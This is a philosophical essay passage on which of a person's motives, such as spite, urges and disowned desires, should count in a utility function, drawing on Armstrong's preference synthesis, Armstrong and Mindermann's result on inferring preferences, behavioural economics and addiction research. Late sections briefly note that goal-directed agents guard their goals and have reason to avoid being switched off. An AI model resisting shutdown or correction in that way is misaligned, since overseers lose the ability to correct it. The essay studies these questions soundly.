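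The procedure starts from partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison of situations that differ in one respect, made within a small mental model that leaves out most of the world. Someone who would rather go to the cinema with a friend than alone is thinking about the film, the friend and herself, and almost nothing else would change her mind. Armstrong looks for preferences in these models because he thinks behaviour alone cannot reveal them, though he admits that this is an assumption he has chosen. Since a person has only a few such thoughts at any moment, he also includes what she would think if someone asked her a short hypothetical question. He keeps the question short because a long one might talk her into a preference she didn't have.

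Armstrong weights each partial preference by how strongly the person feels it. He lowers the weight for extreme situations, where people's concepts may no longer apply. He then groups similar preferences and extends them to cases the person has not considered, so a fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft.

The next step is to put the preferences on a common scale. Armstrong's choice at the time of the interview was mean-max normalisation, which scores the best possible outcome as 1 and the average outcome as 0. If the writer's three options are the only outcomes, her distraction scores become 1 for scrolling, about −0.9 for writing and about −0.1 for the attack.

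The choice of scale can change the result. Suppose distraction has a weight of 0.75 and spite has none. On the original scale, writing scores 1.00 and scrolling scores 0.95. After mean-max normalisation, scrolling ranks higher, with 0.42 to writing's 0.34. Armstrong says he found no method with all the formal properties one would want, but he considers several methods acceptable. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone can compare the intensities of different motives at all.

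The procedure then multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Armstrong expects this to produce compromises, because two preferences are rarely exact opposites. He gives the example of an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming. Suppose the man's altruism has a weight of 1 and his aggression a weight of 0.4. Charity alone totals 1.0 and murder totals 0.4. If charity plus gaming scores 0.9 for altruism and 0.6 for aggression, its total is 1.14, the highest of the three. Similarly, the writer might give her novel a ridiculous character who resembles her rival.

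If only endorsed motives count, the gaming adds no value for the altruist unless he also enjoys it or it quiets the urge. In Armstrong's sum, it has value because it satisfies the aggression itself. This seems right if the altruist is content to have an aggressive side and only wants it kept away from other people, but it is harder to accept if the aggression horrifies him.

### Meta-preferences and their limits

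The procedure treats horror of that kind as a meta-preference. A wish to be more generous raises the weight of generous preferences, and a wish to be rid of a motive lowers that motive's weight. Armstrong arranges meta-preferences in levels, each referring only to those below it, so that no preference can raise its own weight.

A higher-level preference does not always override a lower-level one. Armstrong says that a vague desire to fit some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person, or empathy for an enemy. When someone wants both to be thin and to eat a piece of cake, Armstrong's default does not favour the long-term preference. Many people have meta-preferences that do favour it, and these give it more weight, but the desire for cake still counts.

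Armstrong's 2018 forerunner of this proposal, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, has a more explicit rule. It gives each value a weight, and it separately records how far that value endorses or rejects others. In simplified form:

adjusted weight = max(0, own weight + sum of (weight of each higher value × its endorsement))

Suppose the writer's spite has a weight of 1, and her wish not to be spiteful has a weight of 0.7 and an endorsement of −1 toward the spite. The spite's adjusted weight is 0.3. If the wish had a weight of 1 or more, the adjusted weight would be zero.

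A motive's weight cannot go below zero. Armstrong's example is someone torn between eating bacon and keeping slim who comes to think, "I'm not worried about my weight." She has stopped endorsing slimness, but she hasn't started wanting to be fat. Likewise, a writer can reject her spite toward a rival without wanting the rival to win prizes. A reader commenting on *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* was confused by the two separate numbers, having expected a value that someone judged negatively to get a negative score. The separation is useful because a person can dislike a desire without disliking its object.

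This rule lowers the weight of the writer's spite in every comparison, whereas Heathwood's treatment of disapproval leaves the spite at full strength. Spite therefore adds less even to the score for scrolling, which satisfies it only slightly.

Fears are a difficult case for the procedure. People are afraid of touching fire and don't want to lose that fear. Some are also afraid of flying and wish they weren't, a case Armstrong calls more tricky. Amusement park rides fall in between, because people don't want to be too frightened to go on one but don't want it to feel completely bland and safe. Giving the fear a reduced weight suits rides. It suits flying less well, because a person may reject that fear completely but calmly. If her phobia is intense and her wish to lose it is mild but settled, most of the phobia stays in her utility function.

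The procedure is flawed because it measures a meta-preference by how strongly the person feels it. Someone can be completely certain that a motive is worthless without feeling strongly about it. Watson's mother places no value on drowning her child, and that would still be true if she noticed the urge calmly and forgot it a minute later.

Armstrong does not let meta-preferences take over because he worries about procedures that revise a person's preferences until all the levels agree. Very simple preferences agree most easily, so much of what the person cares about could be lost. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate. Each version endorses a wish that leads to the next, which extends its compassion further. One values insects as much as humans, and a later one values rocks as much as humans and removes humanity because of the damage people do to mountains.

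*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that Armstrong still gives meta-preferences too much influence, because people often say things about how to combine their preferences that would be disastrous if an AI system acted on them. Armstrong answered a similar worry by saying that he would give more weight to ordinary preferences when someone's meta-preferences are terrible. That would help Huck, but only if someone judged his meta-preferences to be terrible, and Huck himself would say that they are the best thing about him.

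Without such a judgement, the result for Huck depends on the starting weights and the size of the discount. Suppose his concern for Jim starts at 1 and his sense of duty to Miss Watson at 0.5. If his conscience lowers the concern by 0.3, to 0.7, his utility function still favours letting Jim go free, but if it lowers the concern by 0.6, to 0.4, his utility function favours turning Jim in. When a person's principles are bad, discounting the motives they don't endorse is less dangerous than vetoing them, but a large enough discount can still favour the wrong act.

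### How much the discount matters

The writer's own case shows how sensitive the result can be. The table uses her original scores and gives ambition its full weight throughout.

| Weight of distraction | Weight of spite | Write | Scroll | Post an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.62 |

She says she endorses her ambition most, her taste for videos less and her spite least. This puts the weights in order but does not fix their sizes. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 fit that order and put writing well ahead of scrolling. Weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.3 also fit it, but they put scrolling slightly ahead.

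In the middle row, writing and scrolling tie. Giving spite a weight of 0.3 breaks the tie in favour of scrolling, because scrolling satisfies her spite a little and writing doesn't satisfy it at all. So a motive she rejects can determine how she should spend the evening, even though the attack comes last. Scrolling beats writing whenever the weight of distraction plus three-tenths of the weight of spite is more than 0.8.

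The form of the discount matters as well as its size. Her spite could end up with a weight of 0.3 because she counts only 30% of it, or because her disapproval subtracts 0.7. These come to the same thing while the spite has a strength of 1. If the grudge doubles, the first method gives it a weight of 0.6 and the second gives it 1.3. With distraction still at 0.8, the scores are:

| Discount on a doubled grudge | Write | Scroll | Post an attack |
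|---|---|---|---|
| Count 30% of it | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.92 |
| Subtract 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.62 |

The attack ranks first once the grudge exceeds about 3.2 times its original strength under a percentage discount, or 1.7 times under the subtraction. In both cases a strong enough grudge still wins, which was the main objection to counting every motive. The middle position only raises the strength required, unless her disapproval reduces the grudge's weight to zero or grows as fast as the grudge.

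One could ask the writer to set the weights herself. Armstrong says that a person's own mental exchange rate between preferences should ultimately determine how to combine them. The writer can probably give a rough rate for distraction, such as an evening of videos being worth about half an evening of good work. But she would say that no amount of humiliation for her rival would make up for losing an hour of work on the chapter.

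If we accept both answers, distraction gets a reduced weight and spite gets none. For motives she rejects only in part, the middle position describes her values better than a simple choice between inclusion and exclusion. If she rejects a motive completely, the middle position agrees with the endorsement view, unless a strong enough motive can keep some weight despite her answer. Letting strength count in this way is hard to justify if the function is meant to represent what she values. It makes more sense if the function is meant to represent her welfare, since a frustrated grudge might be bad for her whatever she thinks of it.

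### Asking the other motives

The writer's verdict on her motives might be biased or uninformed. Another approach is to consider the motives directly. In *Mental subagent implications for AI Safety*, moridinamael (2021) assumes for the sake of argument that a mind consists of subagents, and asks which of them a very capable AI system should try to satisfy. moridinamael suggests that some may be like a toddler who wants everyone to obey, and that a person may contain a part "indistinguishable from Sauron", the tyrant in Tolkien's novels.

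The proposed system checks, for each part of a person, how every other part would feel if that part got its way. It adds up these reactions to score the part, perhaps weighting them by how much suffering they involve, and perhaps ignores parts with very low scores. It repeats the process as parts appear or fade. This resembles Arpaly and Schroeder's view that a motive belongs more fully to a person when it fits with the rest of her, but the proposal measures fit by the other parts' approval.

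moridinamael, who offers this as a first thought, worries that such a process could easily throw out sex because so many selfish and embarrassing impulses surround it, or discard competitiveness and the desire for status. There is a worse problem. The score measures how well a part gets on with the others, and a good motive may have bad company. Suppose the writer's mind contained only pity for her rival, spite and vanity. The numbers below, which are invented, run from −1 for strong dislike to 1 for strong approval.

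| Part that gets its way | Pity's reaction | Spite's reaction | Vanity's reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pity | – | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Spite | −1.0 | – | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Vanity | −0.2 | 0.6 | – | 0.4 |

If the system ignores any part that scores below −1, it drops pity and keeps the other two. Running the check again makes things worse, because pity was the only part that reacted negatively to spite. Without pity, spite's total rises from −0.2 to 0.8. Weighting the reactions by suffering wouldn't reliably help, since thwarting spite may cause the most suffering.

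The post partly guards against this by recommending that we consider what the whole person says she wants, or would say. It defines a genuine want as one that she claims before she gets it and would still claim afterwards. If the writer says she is glad of her pity, that could keep it from being voted out, but then her endorsement decides the outcome instead of the vote. The mutual-approval test is more useful as a warning that a motive is causing conflict, which may be a reason to look into the motive before deciding its weight.

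### A moral test in place of endorsement

Pity seems like the motive to keep in that table because it is kinder than spite, and the procedure could include this judgement directly, as Harsanyi's rule against counting malicious desires does. In a 1977 essay on morality and rational behaviour, he argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person cannot require helping him to hurt another. He held that someone who bears ill will toward others still belongs to the moral community, with the hostile part of his personality excluded.

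The political theorist Robert Goodin named this kind of filtering "laundering" in his 1986 essay *Laundering Preferences*. Laundering removes some preferences before they enter a collective decision, whereas rights rule out some of the decisions that might result. Goodin's defence appeals partly to people's preferences about their own preferences. If the writer wishes she weren't spiteful, a committee that ignores her spite is arguably respecting her wishes. That defence does not cover people who are proud of their spite, so laundering their preferences needs a moral argument like Harsanyi's.

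The two tests often disagree:

| Motive | If endorsement sets the weight | If a moral test filters motives |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's spite | Little or none | Excluded |
| The spite of someone proud of it | Full | Excluded |
| Huck's concern for Jim | Reduced | Full |
| An unwilling smoker's craving | Reduced | Full |

The moral test handles Huck better than endorsement does, and also the proud avenger if the function will guide decisions that affect his victims. It does not apply to the smoker, whose craving is not malicious, so it cannot replace endorsement for most of the wants that people complain about. And if we remove a cruel man's cruelty because cruelty is wrong, the function represents what others should give him instead of what he values.

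Armstrong's procedure corrects mistakes of fact, but if a person is evil, so is the utility function it produces. He considers removing hostile preferences only when combining the functions of different people. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he says it isn't clear where to draw the line, because enjoying a win at a game often includes enjoying the other player's loss. He suggests toning such preferences down. He accepts wanting an opponent to lose to a brilliant strategy at chess, but not wanting someone lowered slowly into boiling acid.

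The writer's pleasure in beating her rival to a prize might still count for something after a reduction of this kind, whereas a strict ban on malice would require someone to work out how much of that pleasure was malicious. But small weights can add up when there are many people. If 1,000 spectators each get 0.01 units of utility from watching a man's humiliation, and he loses 5 units, the total favours humiliating him by 10 to 5. Under Harsanyi's rule, the spectators' enjoyment counts for nothing, however many of them there are.

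## No fact settles which motives belong

Each side in the disputes so far assumes that the writer has a utility function and that people can be right or wrong about what is in it. On another view, she has motives, habits and opinions about both, but no utility function until someone decides how to turn them into numbers. Whether her spite belongs in the function is then also a decision, just as a surveyor has to decide where a mountain begins even though the ground has a definite shape.

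### What behaviour leaves open

The most exact argument for this view comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so that further watching would add nothing. The observer wants to split this behaviour into two parts. One is a reward function, which scores each action in each situation and plays the role of a utility function. The other is a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and lapses. If *p* is the planner, *R* the reward function and π the behaviour, the split fits when

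*p*(*R*) = π

Any reward function is compatible with a person's behavior π, because one possible planner ignores the rewards and produces π regardless. For a less trivial case, take a sensible planner *p* and reward function *R* that together produce π. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, so someone who pursues her goals well behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goals and works against them.

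The writer's evening fits several such pairs. Every row below predicts that she scrolls tonight.

| What she values | Write | Scroll | Post an attack | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three motives | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | She takes the highest score |
| Ambition only | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | Urges add 1.3 to scrolling and 1.4 to the attack, and she takes the highest total |
| The opposite of all three | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.4 | She takes the lowest score |
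| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | She scrolls whatever the scores are |

Scrolling is what she values most in the first row and an error in the second. The first three rows give the same forecast even if her choices are noisy. With β at 5, or at −5 for the third row, the Boltzmann formula gives each of them the forecast it gave earlier for all three motives.

Suppose she now pays for an app that locks her phone. Someone who thinks she values scrolling can call the purchase a mistake, even though it looks like evidence that she values writing and knows her own weakness. Her saying "I wish I were writing" doesn't settle the question either, because that is also behaviour, and some planner will produce it under any reward function. The result therefore covers her endorsements as well as her choices, as long as the observer treats endorsements only as behaviour.

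Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and rewards by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the rewards produces the behaviour in one short step, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than that. One consists of the behaviour plus the statement that the person values nothing. Another awards her a point for whatever she does and none for anything else, which makes her perfectly rational at every moment. Adding just two minus signs turns a sensible pair into its opposite, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

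A sensible pair probably needs more information, since it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Anyone describing what those people really valued would have to specify how far off each price was. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step of the argument as a conjecture. The other steps assume a reasonable programming language, because one could always invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-letter name.

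If a helper can't rule out any reward function, then whatever the helper does, it falls short of the best policy on some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall. For example, if there are two options and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1, a helper who picks one may fall short of the better option by 2, and a helper who tosses a coin may fall short by 1 on average.

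### Looking inside

There may still be a fact about what the writer values, just as a coin that fell overboard landed heads or tails though nobody will ever know which. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, looking inside a person would help reveal her goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which he can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who read the procedure in Alice's head could see which estimate she used, provided they knew what the parts of the procedure stood for.

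The same inspection would rule out some of the rows in the writer's table. It might show that she compares options and takes the better one, which would eliminate the perverse planner. It might even reveal something like Watson's valuational and motivational systems. But it would not settle whether the motivational system's output is part of what she values. Heathwood and Watson could look at the same scan, agree that she is attracted to her rival's humiliation and judges it worthless, and still disagree on that question.

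The theorem shows only that behaviour does not reveal which motives a person has. Even a full list of her motives would not settle which of them count. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to Hume's claim that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. That claim matters more for disowned motives than the theorem does.

People judge one another's aims and lapses all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. For example, a friend who finds the writer watching videos at midnight assumes that people with deadlines want to meet them. But this agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another study in which the order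 of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality is a better assumption than simplicity. It treats apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and attention. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. They think this may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found, and it does make the perverse planner implausible, since nobody saves effort by reliably finding the worst option. It helps less with scrolling, which could be a habit that saves the writer from deciding what to do or a rest that she values. They also say that the assumption ties preferences to how people would act if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed, so an observer who adopts it has already accepted idealisation.

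### The economists' inner agent

Economists who measure welfare by people's preferences have met the same difficulty, because experiments show that choices shift with details that seem irrelevant. Many behavioural economists treat the inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them, a method known as preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They object that these economists use psychology to explain only the shell, and assume the agent inside is rational without explaining how it thinks or giving evidence for it.

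One of their cases is a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug and then considered selling it back valued it at $7.12, although both groups could leave with the same things. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In a 1998 field experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Again, the data don't show which choice was the mistake.

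Similarly, the writer would choose at lunch to spend the evening on her chapter, but at ten o'clock she chooses videos. If her welfare does not depend on the hour, and she is always the best judge of it, her choices should not depend on the hour either. They do, so we must give up one of the two assumptions. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* divides the approaches in this field in much the same way, into those that infer a person's real preferences by requiring them to be independent of context and those that infer them by deferring to the consumer.

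Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made "nudges" popular, say they want to make people better off as those people judge it. They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. But defining complete self-control again raises the problem of which motive should control which. Infante and colleagues draw a comparison with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right to do so, but the child is not mistaken about what she wants.

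They do accept that some choices are mistakes. When energy companies sell an identical product on complicated tariffs, many buyers fail to find the cheapest one, and it is fair to assume that customers would rather pay less. Their choices can be checked against an objective ranking by price. Anyone could also call it an error if the writer paid twice for the same subscription, but there is no such objective ranking of an evening of videos against a finished chapter.

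The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had endorsed preference purification, replied to the paper. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. A later article, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is reasoning well, from structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, purification does not require imagining an inner agent who arrived at them by reasoning.

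That seems a fair answer to the charge of inventing a little person. But like Smith's requirement of coherence, it gives no way to choose between the writer's spite and her objection to it. The critique has less force against the plain endorsement view, because the writer herself says at lunch that she disapproves of the spite, so no one has to reconstruct a person who would. It is still unclear why her judgement at lunch should outrank the one at ten.

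### Preferences made to order

If people work out their preferences only when they have to choose, a utility function built from those preferences records the answers they reached. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a view of this kind. They regard a preference as just a ranking of two options, which people construct from their reasons and from values such as beauty, health or honesty. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by each relevant value, then tries to weigh the results against one another, and then decides. The weighing can fail. Someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure life without political freedom may be unable to say either that one is better or that they are equal.

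On this account, the writer had no rate of exchange between ambition and distraction until somebody asked for one. She comes up with the answer that an evening of videos is worth half an evening's work when asked, and she might give a different figure on another day. If she never considers how well an option would hurt her rival when she evaluates it, her spite affects what she does without being one of the values from which she constructs her preferences. Someone who wants to exclude spite from her utility function then has a psychological reason to do so, though Heathwood could accept all of this and still say that getting what attracts her is good for her.

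Charlie Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* adds that people who agree about every ordinary case can reach very different conclusions when they extend their values to new ones. At present, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to keep their organs as they are would do much the same things. With better technology, the first might happily become a cyborg, while the second would refuse. The writer may never have had to consider whether her ambition is for a good book to exist or to write it herself. If an AI system offered to write the book for her, she would have to decide, and her past thoughts and choices may contain no answer.

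### Several places to come to rest

A person could try to settle such questions by consulting her meta-preferences and revising until nothing further needs to change, a result called a fixed point. In *The self-unalignment problem*, a post about what it means for an AI to serve a divided person, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) object that this only moves the conflict to the level of meta-preferences, because there may be many fixed points.

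This can happen in a simple model of the writer. Suppose that in each round of reflection her spite weakens by half the current strength of her disapproval, and her disapproval by half the current strength of her spite. Neither can fall below zero.

| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite, if it starts stronger | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Disapproval, if spite starts stronger | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
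| Spite, if it starts weaker | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Disapproval, if spite starts weaker | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

After that, nothing changes. She is at peace with herself whether she ends up spiteful with no objection to it or free of spite, but this stability does not make either result the correct one.

Steiner commented on the post that he had come to accept this. He wrote that there are many ways to describe a human being as having preferences, and that any process that claims a unique fixed point "puts its thumb on the scales" somewhere. He thinks many of the fixed points are good, but none is the one right answer. In his view, we need a way of reasoning that is trustworthy by our own standards, and it will lead us to a good outcome.

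Jan Kulveit replied that his concern was that people will end up in a bad place if they don't understand the process they have set up, not the number of fixed points. He would expect a reasonable result from humans deliberating together for thousands of years, but he would not trust a series of ever more powerful language models to deliberate for the equivalent time and decide how to train their successors. Steiner said this was fair.

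The two positions are compatible, and Kulveit's condition is demanding. In the model above, a small difference at the start decides whether the writer ends up spiteful, and she would have to know this before she could sensibly agree to the process. Steiner's test also reintroduces endorsement, because "our own standards" are presumably the ones we approve of. So a process that made everyone content with their grudges would fail the test only because we now disapprove of grudges.

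### The argument from stability

Armstrong and Wei Dai both say there is reason to write a utility function for a person even if she has none, because utility functions are the form of value most likely to survive in an agent that can change itself. Dai has also said that no other form is known to be stable in this way.

An agent with a utility function judges any proposed change by the function it has now. Suppose an agent has the writer's ambition as its only motive and could reprogram itself to care only about distraction. It predicts that it would scroll if it made the change and write if it didn't. Its present function scores scrolling at 0.2 and writing at 1.0, so it refuses, and for the same reason it will give any successor it builds the same function. The writer has no such function to protect her motives. If she could edit them, she might want to delete her spite at lunch and her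 conscience at midnight, and the motives she ended up with would depend on which she deleted first.

This is a serious reason to want a function if a powerful AI system will act on it, but it doesn't help in choosing one. An agent that cared only about hurting the rival would guard its goal just as faithfully. Stability also preserves mistakes, and a function fixed when the writer was nineteen might have given no weight to novels. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that agents with a wide range of utility functions have reason to avoid being switched off. The function could include a wish for further growth, but then someone has to say which changes count as growth.

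Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rationality requires a utility function. The usual argument that it does is that an agent without one can be led through a series of bad trades. Suppose the writer can't rank an evening's work against an evening with her brother. She swaps the work for the visit, then swaps the visit for a slightly shorter evening's work, and ends up with less than she had. Following recent work in decision theory, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She has to remember what she turned down, but she doesn't need a complete ranking. This shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not be easy to exploit, but it leaves open Dai's concern, which was what such an agent would do if it could rewrite itself.

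### Whether a choice of motives can be wrong

Even if the question calls for a decision, someone who decided to put only spite in the writer's function could still be criticized. Similarly, a surveyor who puts the foot of a mountain in the sea has made a bad decision, even though there was no exact line to find.

Some criticisms of a proposed utility function would be about facts. Anyone who says the woman has no ambition, or that her vow saved her brother, is mistaken. Other criticisms would be about what the function is for. A function that contains only spite would predict her behavior poorly, because she sometimes writes, and would be a terrible guide for the friend holding her phone. A function can also be criticized as inconsistent. Someone who leaves out her spite because she rejects it, but includes a compulsion she rejects just as completely, needs to explain the difference.

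Two people might pass all these tests and still disagree about whether her spite should have a weight of 0 or 0.3. If there is no fact to settle it, neither has made a mistake, though each can still describe cases that might change the other's mind. People who believe that cruelty is worthless whatever anyone thinks of it will say that one of the two is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not refute this belief, because it shows only that they could not have learned it by watching how people behave, and few of them would claim they had.

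## Whether the parts have wants that can count

Even if someone has to decide which of the writer's motives go into her utility function, not everything that moves her is a candidate. A motive can be given a weight only if it favours some outcomes over others, so it has to be at least something like a preference. A sneeze doesn't qualify, and Alexander argued in 2011 that the urges people disown don't either.

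Critics, including Hanson, told Alexander that the fair way to treat the unconscious mind was to compromise with it. Alexander replied that a compromise needs a partner who wants something.

### Alexander's buttons

His example is a dieter tempted by a cookie. If the cookie were in a shop and a red button would teleport it into the dieter's stomach, he would feel no urge to press it. If a green button would remove his urge to eat cookies, he would press it without hesitation, even though he would then eat fewer of them. And if someone took the cookie away and distracted him until he forgot it, he wouldn't be upset when he remembered.

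A boy who wants to be an astronaut, by contrast, would press a button that made him one. He would avoid a button that removed the ambition, because then he would never go to space. If someone distracted him and he missed the deadline for astronaut school, he would be angry later.

Alexander concludes that the boy's goal behaves like a real preference and the dieter's urge does not, because no part of the dieter's brain is trying to bring about a world in which he eats more cookies. He says the unconscious has "tendencies and not preferences", and compares it to a tornado, which destroys towns without wanting to. Giving in to an urge can still be sensible for practical reasons. Foresters, for example, light controlled burns because putting out every small fire leaves fuel for an enormous one. On this view, the writer's Sunday of videos may be good policy, but she doesn't owe it to her urge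 for distraction.

The comparison is not a convincing reason to give the urge no weight. Making a deal requires a partner who understands promises, but something can have interests without that understanding. For example, a baby's wants matter even though it can't negotiate.

The red button is also an odd test because it leaves out the eating. A fairer test would be a button that put a warm cookie in the dieter's mouth. People who order dessert on their phones at midnight are doing something very similar.

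A want can also fail the tests and still be worth something. Someone at a concert may suddenly hope the band will play a particular song. She would have forgotten the wish if she had left early, and she wouldn't mind losing it. Still, hearing the song while she wants to is a small good for her. The tests pick out goals that a person pursues from one situation to the next, which matter a great deal to anyone planning her life, but they miss momentary pleasures.

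### A grudge that passes

Some motives that people disown pass all of Alexander's tests. A man might hate his brother for twenty years over their father's will. He would press a button that made his brother lose his house. If he fell ill and missed a chance to spoil his brother's promotion, he would be furious when he recovered. When friends offer to arrange a reconciliation, he finds an excuse, because forgiveness would let his brother get away with it. Yet in quiet moments he sincerely says that the grudge has poisoned his life and that he despises it.

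He may disown the grudge even though he refuses to give it up, since people also hold on to much milder motives that they dislike. One of Alexander's readers hated his own procrastination but shied away from trying techniques against it, "out of fear they might actually work".

The case shows that the green button test is ambiguous. If the result depends on what the man would do after calm reflection, then the test measures whether he endorses the grudge, and it can't be used as independent evidence that disowned motives aren't preferences. If it depends on what he would do while gripped by the grudge, the grudge passes the test. Similarly, the writer would take a pill against her spite if offered it at lunch, but she might not take it at night, just after seeing her rival's name on a prize shortlist.

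| Motive | Would the person press a button that satisfied it? | Would he refuse a button that removed it? | Would he mind having missed his chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dieter's urge for a cookie | No, according to Alexander | No | No |
| The boy's wish to be an astronaut | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An addict's craving for heroin | Yes | Often not | Often not, once it has passed |
| The man's grudge | Yes | Yes, while he feels it | Yes |

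A reader pointed out to Alexander that someone who craves heroin invents new ways to get it as well as repeating what worked last time. Alexander conceded that his model was too simple and that he would have to think further. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) quotes a description of addicts who have to find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a purchase. This means solving new problems every day, which a tornado does not do.

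But their review also contains evidence for Alexander's side. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to light a cigarette. A craving therefore seems to have an aim only some of the time, whereas a boy who wants to be an astronaut still wants it when there is no rocket nearby.

Alexander also criticized conscious ideals, noting that people who believe helping others is the most important thing usually give away much less than half their income. If a motive must reliably steer behaviour to count as a preference, then some of the motives people are proudest of won't count, just as the desire for the cookie doesn't.

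### Wanting without liking

Even if a motive has an aim, achieving it might do nothing for the person. Until the late 1980s, the psychologist Kent Berridge assumed, like most of his field, that wanting and liking always went together and that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. He recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that experiments on rats forced him and his colleagues to change their minds.

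A rat licks its lips when it tastes something sweet and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as a human baby does. Drugs that block dopamine had no effect on the lip-licking, though Berridge had expected them to reduce it. The researchers then used a toxin to remove 98 to 99% of the dopamine from two regions of rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet the rats still licked their lips as usual when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike the taste, so the reaction was more than a fixed reflex. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without any sign that they enjoyed it more.

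A rat's face is only indirect evidence of pleasure, but studies of people support the same conclusion. Robinson and Berridge report that suppressing dopamine reduces how much people say they want food or drugs but not how much they say they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have low dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are too apathetic to seek them out.

Berridge puts this kind of "wanting" in quotation marks. It makes a cue, such as the sight of a bottle, grab a person's attention and draw her toward it. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes him and a colleague as saying that it "need not have a conscious goal". So it is less like a considered preference than the ordinary word suggests.

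According to Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of some vulnerable people oversensitive for months or years. Drug cues then trigger more and more "wanting", while liking stays the same or declines. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more over time, but their liking for it stayed high and stable. Some medicines for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may have strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating.

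Most of these people probably still enjoy what they want to some extent. In one experiment, though, experienced cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were placebo and that they were choosing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In another experiment, researchers stimulated part of rats' brains whenever the rats encountered a rod that gave painful shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Robinson and Berridge take the rats' behavior as proof that intense "wanting" can exist without any liking, and think the same may happen in a few extreme human addictions.

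Suppose, similarly, that the writer opens her rival's web page forty times in an evening. She never enjoys it and doesn't expect to, she feels worse after each look, and she wishes she would stop. Her spite has defenders because she relishes the thought of her rival's embarrassment, but the urge to open the page gives her no pleasure to weigh against her disapproval. It isn't clear that the urge passes even Heathwood's test of genuine attraction. The only remaining reason to count it is that it moves her, as Quinn's strange state moved him to turn on radios.

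A dopamine drug that gives a patient the urge to gamble plausibly changes what he does but not what he values. Anyone who would still count the urge has to say that a motive counts if it has the power to move a person. That view is less plausible, because it implies that a doctor adds gambling to what the patient values by prescribing the drug and removes it by lowering the dose.

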